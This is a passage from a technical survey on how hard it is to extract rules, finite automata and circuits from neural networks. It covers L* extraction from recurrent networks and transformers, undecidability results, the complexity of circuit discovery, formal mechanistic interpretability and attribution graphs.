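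Units that are almost never active cause a similar problem, even when the attacker sees exact outputs. For example, a network can encode a secret combination of 40 values, each 0 or 1. For each real-valued input xi, the network computes 2·xi − 1 if the i-th secret value is 1 and 1 − 2·xi if it is 0, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A final unit adds the 40 clipped values, subtracts 39, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

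If any input is on the wrong side of 1/2, its clipped value is 0, so the sum is at most 39 and the output is 0. There are 2^40 possible combinations of sides, and each run rules out at most one. The hidden-input problem from the start of this section therefore also occurs in real-valued networks with only two hidden layers. This network doesn't meet Daniely and Granot's condition on layer sizes, because it has 80 units in its first hidden layer and only 40 inputs.

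As before, "the output is always 0" is an excellent approximation to this network. But in 2022, Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka showed that some ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn even approximately from queries. Their result assumes that suitable pseudorandom functions exist, meaning functions whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from coin flips without a secret key. The result holds for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an unusual choice of inputs.

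### Questions that remain after copying

Copying a network doesn't answer questions about what it does on all inputs. The hardness results for checking rules, finding the smallest DNF and finding the smallest sufficient reason all assume that the weights are available, so an attacker with a perfect copy would face the same difficulties as the network's owner.

When a network's weights can be recovered efficiently from its outputs, black-box access is nearly as good as white-box access, because an attacker can recover the weights and then use any method that reads them. Any question about such a network that is hard for the attacker to answer must therefore be hard for its owner too.

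## What changes when the network reads sequences?

All the networks so far have a fixed number of input features. A network that reads text must handle inputs of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs. For a network with n yes/no features, we can answer any question about its function by trying all 2^n inputs, though this may take very long. We can't try every sequence when their length is unlimited, and for some questions no algorithm exists.

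The classic network for sequences is the recurrent network. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its state. After reading each symbol, it computes a new state from the old state and that symbol. At the end of the sequence, it turns the last state into an output, such as "accept" or "reject".

A DNF refers to a fixed list of features, so it can't describe how a network that reads sequences behaves on all inputs. Extraction methods for these networks typically produce a finite automaton instead, and *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) reviews them.

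### Finite automata

A finite automaton also updates a state after each symbol, but it has only finitely many states. This one accepts the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row:

| State | What the automaton has read | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No 00, and the last symbol isn't 0 | B | A | Yes |
| B | No 00, and the last symbol is 0 | C | A | Yes |
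| C | 00 somewhere | C | C | No |

Each transition is an if-then rule, such as "if the state is B and the next symbol is 0, move to C". On the string 1001, the automaton starts in A, moves to A, B, C and C in turn, and rejects the string.

An automaton can be much smaller than a DNF. For parity, two states are enough for strings of any length.

### How L* builds an automaton

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) finds the smallest automaton for an unknown set of strings. It uses membership and equivalence queries, like the methods for learning Boolean rules described earlier. L* records the answers in a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings to add to them. If two rows differ, some ending gives different results for the two strings, so the strings must lead to different states.

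Suppose the unknown set is the one above. L* starts with the empty string as its only row and "add nothing" as its only column. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all in the set, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample might be 00. The proposed automaton treats 0 like the empty string, but adding a 0 to them gives 00, which is not in the set, and 0, which is. L* therefore adds the ending 0 as a new column:

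| String | In the set? | In the set with 0 added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | A |
| 0 | Yes | No | B |
| 00 | No | No | C |

To find the transitions, L* extends each string by one symbol and looks for a matching row. For example, 01 and 010 are both in the set, so 01 matches the row for the empty string. Reading 1 in state B therefore leads to A. The second proposal is correct, so L* finishes after 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

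L* takes time polynomial in the number of states when a teacher answers both membership and equivalence queries. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) contrasts this with finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples, which is NP-hard.

### Recurrent networks as teachers

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher for L*. They answered equivalence queries by comparing the automaton L* proposed with a second one they built from the network's internal states.

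The second automaton groups the network's states into regions and treats each region as one state. At first there is only one region. The program explores both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, until it finds one of two conflicts:

- The network and the L* automaton disagree about a string. The string is then a counterexample.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Some ending distinguishes those two states, so the program adds it to both strings and runs the network on them. Either the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the region contains network states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

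Every counterexample found this way is real. But the two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network, so the final automaton is not guaranteed to match it.

The method worked well on small languages. For the Tomita grammars, seven standard test languages whose automata have at most five states, it found the right automaton every time in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact target 36 times. In one of the others, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues also tried an older method, which divides each dimension of the network's state into equal intervals in advance. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds on the networks they tried it on, and its automata often had more than 60,000 states.

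Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this at every depth, because that requires keeping track of an unlimited number of open parentheses. With each new counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead, L* reached only depth three. One network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but a counterexample showed that it accepted an unbalanced string.

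The method failed on a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @. L* kept adding states, and after 178 seconds it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network, but the attempt exposed errors that had not shown up on the test set.

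### Exact arithmetic and undecidable questions

Equivalence queries are difficult for a deeper reason than the number of strings. In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its units store exact fractions. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, outline the main idea, which is that a single unit can store a whole stack of bits. A stack with bits b1, b2, b3 and so on from the top down becomes the number

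q = b1/4 + b2/16 + b3/64 + …

For the stack 1, 0, 1, q is 17/64. If the top bit b1 is 1, q is at least 1/4, and otherwise it is at most 1/12. Clipping 6q − 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1 therefore gives b1. The network can remove the top bit by computing 4q − b1, which here gives 1/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. It can add a bit b on top by computing (q + b)/4.

Two stacks can serve as the memory of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The machine's memory is a long tape, and each stack holds the part of the tape on one side of the machine's current position. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) reports that 886 hidden units are enough to simulate any Turing machine. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, the network reads its whole input and then keeps computing for as long as the program needs.

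Chen and colleagues studied recurrent language models that don't have this extra time. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible next symbol and to the end of the string. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities given to each of its symbols and to its end. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether two such models with ReLU units and rational weights give every string the same probability.

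The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The model reads a string of a's and simulates one step of the program per letter. While the program is running, the model gives probability 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string. At the step where the program stops, the probability of the end rises to about 73%. The program therefore never stops if and only if the model agrees on every string with one that always gives 1/2 to each.

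The same network shows that we can't always compute how many hidden units a function needs. A model that always predicts 1/2 and 1/2 needs none, so the smallest equivalent network has no hidden units exactly when the program never stops.

Marzouk and de la Higuera applied this argument to extracted automata. An automaton with a single state can also continue with probability 1/2 and stop with probability 1/2. No algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model is equivalent to even this automaton. Trying strings one after another will eventually reveal any difference, but the search never ends if there is none. The distance between a network and an automaton is also uncomputable, because a distance of 0 would mean they are equivalent.

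One version of the distance problem is decidable. Suppose we know that the network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1, and so do the automaton's. To find out whether any string's two probabilities differ by more than 0.01, we compare them one string at a time until the strings we have checked account for at least 99% of each model's total probability. No remaining string can have a probability above 0.01 in either model, so no remaining difference can exceed 0.01. This works for any activation function we can compute. However, Chen and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether a network's probabilities add up to 1, so we need to know this from some other source.

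### Finite precision and bounded length

These undecidability results assume numbers with unlimited precision. In the stack encoding, each extra bit on the stack takes two more binary digits, so a unit with 16 binary digits after the point can store a stack of at most eight bits.

With finite precision, a recurrent network is a finite automaton. If its state consists of D numbers with k bits each, it has at most 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). We could in principle write out this automaton and compare it with an extracted one. For deterministic automata, in which the current state and input symbol determine the next state, the comparison takes time polynomial in the number of states, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). But a network with 100 state values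 of 16 bits each can have 2^1600 states.

Bounding the length of the strings also makes equivalence decidable. For strings of at most n symbols, we can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward network by making one copy of its units for each symbol. If n is small, the problem resembles the rule-checking problems discussed earlier. But when n is written in binary, it can be far larger than its number of digits. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that in this case, with exact arithmetic, equivalence is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so equivalence has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

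Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and an automaton differ by more than a given amount on strings up to a given length, even if the network's numbers have only two bits. However, the network in this proof ignores which symbols it reads. The proof encodes a logical formula in the automaton, which chooses a clause at random and checks whether the string satisfies it. The result therefore shows that a probabilistic automaton can be hard to compare with even a trivial network, not that the network itself is hard to analyse.

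### Does a transformer accept any input?

Most current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the sequence scores the other positions and collects information from those with high scores, a step called attention. A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked how hard it is to decide whether a transformer that accepts or rejects sequences accepts at least one. Many rule-checking questions reduce to this one. For example, the rule "in every accepted sequence, a value follows each key" fails exactly when the transformer accepts some sequence that breaks it.

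Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability using a tiling problem. Given a set of tiles and a list of which tiles may be neighbours, the task is to fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The triangle may have any number of rows, but the first and last tiles are fixed. A tiling can be written as a sequence, row by row. Counting rows from 0, the tile below a tile in row i comes i + 1 places later. For each set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer with four layers that finds each tile's neighbours by attention and accepts exactly the valid tilings. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid tiling exists, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any input.

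The table gives their results and, in the last row, one from Bergsträßer and colleagues. NEXPTIME is defined like NP but with exponential instead of polynomial time, and EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory.

| Arithmetic | Input length | Does the transformer accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
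| Exact | At most n, written as n tally marks | NP-complete |
| Exact | At most n, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed number of bits, attention to a single position | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

Whether a transformer accepts at least one sequence becomes decidable when it computes with a fixed number of bits, because it can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer and colleagues prove that, when the position codes repeat, any accepted sequence above a certain exponential length contains a part we can remove without changing the output. Searching up to that length is therefore enough.

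Sälzer and colleagues use hardmax attention in their undecidability and hardness proofs, which means that only the positions with the highest score count. They leave open whether the results extend to softmax attention, which practical transformers use and which gives every position some weight.

### Small transformers with enormous automata

In the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, each position attends to exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. Attention can be restricted to earlier or later positions, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate. Sälzer and colleagues' definition has no such restrictions or tie-breaking, which probably explains why the complexity in the last row of the table is higher.

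Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the shortest sequence a transformer accepts can have a length of about 2^(2^N), even though the transformer's size is only polynomial in N. For N = 4, a transformer can be built to accept only sequences that list 16 cells, numbered 0000 to 1111, with a symbol in each. A longer sequence can record the contents of these cells at each step of a computation, and the transformer can check that each step follows from the last. With 2^N cells, the computation can count through about 2^(2^N) different contents before it stops, and an accepted sequence has to record all of them.

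An automaton that accepts the same sequences needs more states than the shortest accepted sequence has symbols. Otherwise it would visit some state twice while reading that sequence, and we could cut the symbols between the two visits to get a shorter accepted sequence. For N = 8, the automaton would need on the order of 2^256 states, or about 10^77. L* can't avoid this, because the automaton it would have to output is too large to write down. A recurrent network with fixed precision would also need to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

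Linear temporal logic can express rules about sequences more compactly than automata can. Its formulas can refer to what happens before or after a position. For example, a formula for the sequences ab, abab, ababab and so on can require that the last letter is b, that every b comes directly after an a, and that every a except the first comes directly after a b. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent formula at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and that some transformers need an exponentially larger formula. An equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

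### Rules extracted from transformers

Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output step in place of a recurrent network's state. They trained the transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32 from simple languages, such as parentheses nested to a limited depth or strings that start with 1. In 17 of 18 runs on six of these languages, they recovered the target automaton exactly, usually in 0.3 seconds or less.

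Parity was the exception. On strings of length 100, the transformers predicted the parity automaton's state with only 46% accuracy, and the extracted automata agreed with the transformers on only 50% of predictions. The parity automaton has just two states, but the transformers had not learned it beyond their training length. A network trained on a task with a short description therefore may not have a short description itself.

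*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer with an automaton that has continuous states, then applies L* to that automaton. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states correspond to this intermediate automaton rather than to the transformer.

A language model outputs a probability instead of a decision to accept or reject. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to convert transformers into weighted automata, which assign a number to each string. Like L*, the method uses a table of beginnings and endings, but it includes all of them up to length θ. With s possible symbols, the table has roughly s^(2θ) entries, which is about a million for two symbols and θ = 10, but about 1.6 × 10^28 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 3. The paper presents this as the main obstacle to verifying practical language models with automata.

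Extraction can also produce programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training often implemented simple programs. Transformers that failed on longer inputs may have no short program. According to the paper, a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, although parts of one might have simple programs for individual tasks.

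*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extracts rules for individual features inside GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The simplest rules are skip-grams, which are pairs of tokens with any number of other tokens between them. One feature in the first layer is active on words like "then" when a word like "If" comes earlier. The full rule for a feature is an OR of such pairs, much like a DNF. These rules predicted relatively well when features were active, and adding more pairs improved the predictions. But the rules are approximations tested on samples of text, so they may fail on other sequences.

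## Is it easier to find the circuit inside a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network for the circuit that produces a particular behaviour, instead of restating the network's whole function as rules or an automaton. A circuit is a subset of the network's units, with the connections between them. If a few dozen units out of a million were enough to produce a behaviour, a person could study those and ignore the rest.

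Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that existing methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results and often find circuits that don't behave like the network. They therefore asked how hard the underlying search problems are for feedforward networks.

### Four questions about a circuit

A small network is enough to show the main queries. It has one input, which we set to 1. Four units in the first hidden layer, v1 to v4, copy the input. The second hidden layer also has four units, e12, e13, e23 and e34. Unit e12 computes max(0, v1 + v2 − 1), so it is on only if v1 and v2 both are, and the other three work the same way with their own pairs. The network outputs 1 if at least three of the second-layer units are on. Here all four are on, so the output is 1.

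To remove a unit, we fix its output at 0, which researchers call zero-ablation. We can then ask four questions:

- Which hidden units are a *sufficient circuit*, meaning that they give the network's output on their own? Here v1, v2, v3, e12, e13 and e23 do.
- Is a sufficient circuit *minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it is also sufficient, or even *minimum*, meaning that no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer units? If we remove only e12, the other seven units are a minimal circuit, because we now need all three remaining second-layer units and all four copies. It is not minimum, since the circuit above has six.
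- Which units could we remove from the full network to change its output? Removing v1 is enough, because it switches off e12 and e13.
- Which units could we *patch*, meaning give them the values they have on another input, so that the network produces the other input's output? On the input 0 the output is 0, and patching v1 is enough to get it.

Each question has a version for one input, or a short list of inputs, and a version for all possible inputs. A very small circuit can satisfy the one-input version of sufficiency. For example, the network that computes a formula with four clauses outputs 1 only when all four clause units are on. If an input makes some clause false, the network outputs 0, and any single clause unit is a sufficient circuit because one unit can't reach the threshold either. Such a circuit gives the right output but doesn't show which clause failed.

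### Finding a small circuit means finding a clique

Adolfi and colleagues use the clique problem to prove that small sufficient circuits are hard to find. A clique is a group of points in a graph in which every two points are joined by an edge, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is NP-complete.

The network above is the translation of a graph with four points and the edges {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, for k = 3. Each point has a unit in the first hidden layer, and each edge has one in the second. The output unit needs three active edge units because a clique of three points has three edges. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least three edge units and the units for all their endpoints. A limit of six hidden units leaves room for only three points, and three edges fit among three points only if the points form a clique, as points 1, 2 and 3 do in this graph.

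For general k, a clique has k(k − 1)/2 edges, so we use that number as the output threshold and allow k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden units. The network then has a sufficient circuit of the permitted size exactly when the graph has a clique of k points. (If the graph has too few edges to reach the threshold at all, it has no such clique, and we don't need the network.)

The translated network has only two hidden layers, one input and one output, and all its weights are 1. For k = 10, the circuit we are looking for has 55 hidden units. But the graph may have 1,000 points, and trying every group of ten would mean checking about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. With k as the parameter, Clique is the standard example of a problem that theorists believe is not fixed-parameter tractable. So finding a circuit can be hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small, narrow and shallow.

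The search is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the number of units in the whole network, because we can try every subset of units. It is also tractable if depth and width are both limited, since together they limit the total number of units. However, trying every subset is impractical for networks of realistic size.

### Removing, patching and approximating

The hitting set problem from earlier, finding the fewest elements that include at least one from every set in a collection, gives a short proof that the other queries are hard too. We build a network with one first-layer unit per element, all of them on, and one second-layer unit per set, which is on only if all of its elements' units are on. The network outputs 1 if any second-layer unit is on, so changing the output requires switching off every second-layer unit. We only need to consider removing first-layer units, because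 instead of removing a set's unit we can remove the unit of one of its elements, which switches off the set's unit and possibly others. The smallest removal that changes the output therefore has the same size as the smallest hitting set. If another input turns all the first-layer units off, patching in values from that input has the same effect as removing units, so the proof covers patching too.

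The table gives the complexity of these queries. Its last row is a more modest query, explained below.

| Query | One input | All inputs | Still hard for small k in shallow networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-p-complete | Yes |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Yes |
| Can patching at most k units give another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Yes |
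| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | A few checks, each coNP-complete | Not for one input |

For one input, a smallest sufficient circuit is easier to find than a smallest sufficient reason. Checking a circuit takes only one run of the network, because the units left out are all set to 0, whereas the features left out of a sufficient reason may take any values. We can therefore translate the circuit problem into a formula for a satisfiability solver.

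This advantage disappears when the circuit has to match the network on every input. In the network that computes a formula, a circuit with one clause unit always outputs 0, so it matches the network on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Even checking one proposed circuit is therefore coNP-hard, and the search is as hard as finding the smallest DNF.

Approximate answers are often hard to find as well. For many of the hard queries, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method: ones that are wrong on only a few problems, ones that are right with high probability on each problem, and ones that are always right but only usually fast. For removal and patching, the hitting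 set proof gives a stronger result, ruling out a guarantee within any constant factor of the smallest number of units.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues found that one weaker kind of circuit, the quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, is easy to compute. It must contain at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal stops the circuit from being sufficient, but it may also include any number of units it doesn't need.

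The algorithm is a binary search. We put the hidden units in some order and look for a number m such that removing the first m units keeps the output but removing the next one as well changes it. Such an m exists because removing no units keeps the output and, we assume, removing all of them changes it. We first try removing half the units. If the output changes, we search for m in the first half, and otherwise in the second. We keep halving until we find m. The units after the first m are a quasi-minimal circuit, and the first of them is its breaking point. For a network with a million hidden units, the search takes about 20 runs.

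On the eight-unit network, suppose the order is v1 to v4, then e12, e13, e23 and e34. Removing the first four units changes the output, and so does removing the first two, or just v1. After three runs, the search identifies v1 as the breaking point and returns the entire network as the "circuit". If we reverse the order, the search removes e34 and stops at e23, leaving seven units. Both results are larger than the six-unit circuit, and the algorithm doesn't estimate by how much.

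The same search works for patching, starting with no units patched and ending with all of them patched. In both cases we find one unit that certainly matters to the circuit, and can use it to break the behaviour, but we don't learn which other units matter. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour on the inputs tested but is not faithful to the network in general.

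### Circuits with a proof

A circuit that matches the network on a list of images may stop matching it when the pixels change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verifiers to rule this out within a region around each image. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit, and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. This covers infinitely many inputs, but only a small part of the input space.

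They also address the objection that, under zero-ablation, a unit is set to 0 even though its value might never be 0 in normal operation. In their patching test, the circuit has to give nearly the right output for every combination of values that the removed parts could have on some input in the region. This test is stricter than zero-ablation in the same way that a sufficient reason is stricter than a one-input circuit, because the removed parts are no longer set to one known value.

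Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality. In their example, six units compute functions of two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, and the network outputs 1 when an odd number of the units are 1. The units are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = (x1 XOR x2), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1, and v6, which is always 0. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 has no effect, the network outputs x2.

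| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some unit breaks the circuit | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | v1 |

The locally minimal circuit is misleading because v2 and v3 cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v1, which is correct by itself. Tests used in practice can miss such pairs. For example, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in transformers that fit formulas to data, patches one component at a time and counts a circuit as minimal if each patch lowers performance by at least a set amount. One version of this test averages the drop over a dataset, so it may also reject a component that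 is essential on a few inputs but unimportant on the rest.

Stronger forms of minimality generally need more checks, each a call to the verifier. With 100 components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take around 5,000. But if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a single pass of 100 checks is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity and prove that it holds when the circuit has to pass both the input test and the patching test, the patching region includes the input region, and any values that different parts of the network can take separately can also occur together.

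The last condition is strict. In the three-unit network from the section on rule checking, h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h3 = max(0, x2 − x1) can each reach 1, but they are never positive on the same input. Networks whose units depend on each other in this way don't meet the condition, so the proof doesn't cover them.

When monotonicity does hold, blocking sets can also be used to find a smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of units whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set, and Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest set of units meeting this condition, called a smallest hitting set, is a smallest circuit. The eight-unit clique network is monotone because none of its units can turn another off. Its one-unit blocking sets are v1, v2 and v3, so every sufficient circuit contains these three. The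 two-unit blocking sets that contain none of them are any two edge units, and v4 together with e12, e13 or e23. The smallest hitting set is therefore v1, v2, v3, e12, e13 and e23, which is the six-unit circuit.

Solvers can often find a smallest hitting set in practice. The method can also stop early, because the size of a smallest hitting set for only some of the blocking sets is still a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit. Here, the one-unit blocking sets show that at least three units are needed.

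### What the proofs cost

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition and used α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three tasks. A convolutional filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image. The table compares circuits found by testing sampled inputs with circuits found by calling the verifier before each removal. "Robust" means the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

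| Task | Average size: sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average time: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 / 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 / 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 / 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 seconds |

All of the proved circuits are robust because the method removes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays robust without it. It is more informative that most sampled circuits fail the same test, even though they have only one to three fewer components on average. Proving takes roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling.

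The patching test gave similar results. Circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero passed it in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the task, and those found by setting the removed parts to their average values passed in 33% to 63%. For MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, averaging 17 units compared with 19 or 20.

In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues required circuits to pass both tests and computed lower bounds on circuit size from blocking sets with at most three components. Some circuits found by removing components one at a time matched the bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed. So hitting set problems can be manageable for particular networks, despite the worst-case theorem. The main obstacle to using these methods on larger networks is the verifier, which has to analyse the network and the circuit together at every step.

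### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers who study language models use approximate methods instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such a model often serve many unrelated functions, so the researchers first trained a substitute model that replaces the units outside the attention layers with 30 million features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme.

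The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect each other and the output. They remove the parts that contribute little and group related features by hand.

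For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the original model works this way by changing its activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

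Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they have tried. They describe the published examples as success cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A feature's absence is also hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have lacked the relevant features.

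An attribution graph resembles a sufficient circuit for one input, but it does not exactly answer any of the formal queries above. It describes the substitute model, and it matches the original on that prompt only when error terms that nobody can interpret are added. The pruning also does not guarantee that the graph is minimal, even approximately.

The experiments on the original model are closer to a formal query. Replacing Texas with California resembles the patching query for a single prompt, because it takes features from one input, applies them to another and produces the output that belongs to the first. However, Lindsey and colleagues choose the strength of the features, whereas the formal query uses their exact values. Checking that such a change works only requires running the model, which is fast even for a very large model. The hard part of the formal query is finding the smallest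 such change, or proving that none exists below a given size, and the experiments do neither.

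## Which networks and which rules allow efficient extraction?

The hardness proofs rely on networks with many hidden units, large weights, many inputs, or features whose effect depends on other features. Extraction can be fast when a network lacks one of these properties, or when an approximate or non-minimal answer is good enough.

### Listing the rules of a single unit

Each feature of a perceptron can push the output in only one direction. If a feature has a negative weight, we can make the weight positive by replacing the feature with its negation and adjusting the threshold. Doing this for every negative weight makes the perceptron monotone, so its maximally general rules form its unique smallest DNF.

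*Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger) lists these rules with a tree search. The search sorts the features from heaviest to lightest and builds sets by adding only features that come later in the order. When a set's total weight reaches the threshold, the set is a rule and the search stops extending it. An improved version also skips any set that would stay below the threshold even with all the later features added.

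For the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, the search starts with the empty set and adds x1. Adding any one of x2, x3 or x4 to x1 gives a rule. The search then tries x2 without x1, adds x3 and x4, and finds the fourth rule. It skips x2 with x4, and every set that starts with x3 or x4, because their weights add up to less than 6. It visits 8 of the 16 possible sets.

Every set the improved search enters leads to at least one rule, so with n features it enters at most about n sets per rule. Bader and colleagues found that it entered about four per rule in tests on random perceptrons with up to 20 inputs. The time per rule is therefore short, but there may be too many rules. Majority on 21 features, for example, has 352,716. In networks with hidden layers, substituting each unit's rules into those of the next layer can also make the formula grow exponentially.

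Nested formulas are sometimes much shorter than a DNF. The algorithm in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) starts with the feature that has the largest weight, x1. If x1 reaches the threshold alone, the formula is "x1 OR (a formula for the rest)". If the other features can't reach the threshold without x1, the formula is "x1 AND (a formula for the rest)". When one of these cases applies at every step, the algorithm takes polynomial time and each feature appears at most once in the formula.

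If neither case applies, the algorithm tests whether the unit computes an M-of-N rule. If that fails too, it handles x1 = 1 and x1 = 0 separately. For the running perceptron, this gives

(x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4)) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4).

The splitting takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm can also miss a simple rule. For example, a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and threshold 29 computes "at least 3 of the first six features". But the M-of-N test always includes all seven features, so the algorithm returns a formula in which features appear 34 times.

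### Reading off the nearest M-of-N rule

We can always find an M-of-N rule quickly if it only has to resemble a unit. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, compare the unit's weights with a template for each candidate rule. For features that are −1 or 1, the template for "at least M of N" gives each of the N listed features weight p, or −p if the rule negates it. All other features get weight 0, and the bias is (1 + N − 2M)·p. A formula gives the value of p that brings the template closest to the unit's weights.

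A unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, but Alexander and Mozer need to check only 110 templates. For a given M and N, the closest template always lists the N features whose weights are largest in absolute value. The number of templates grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs.

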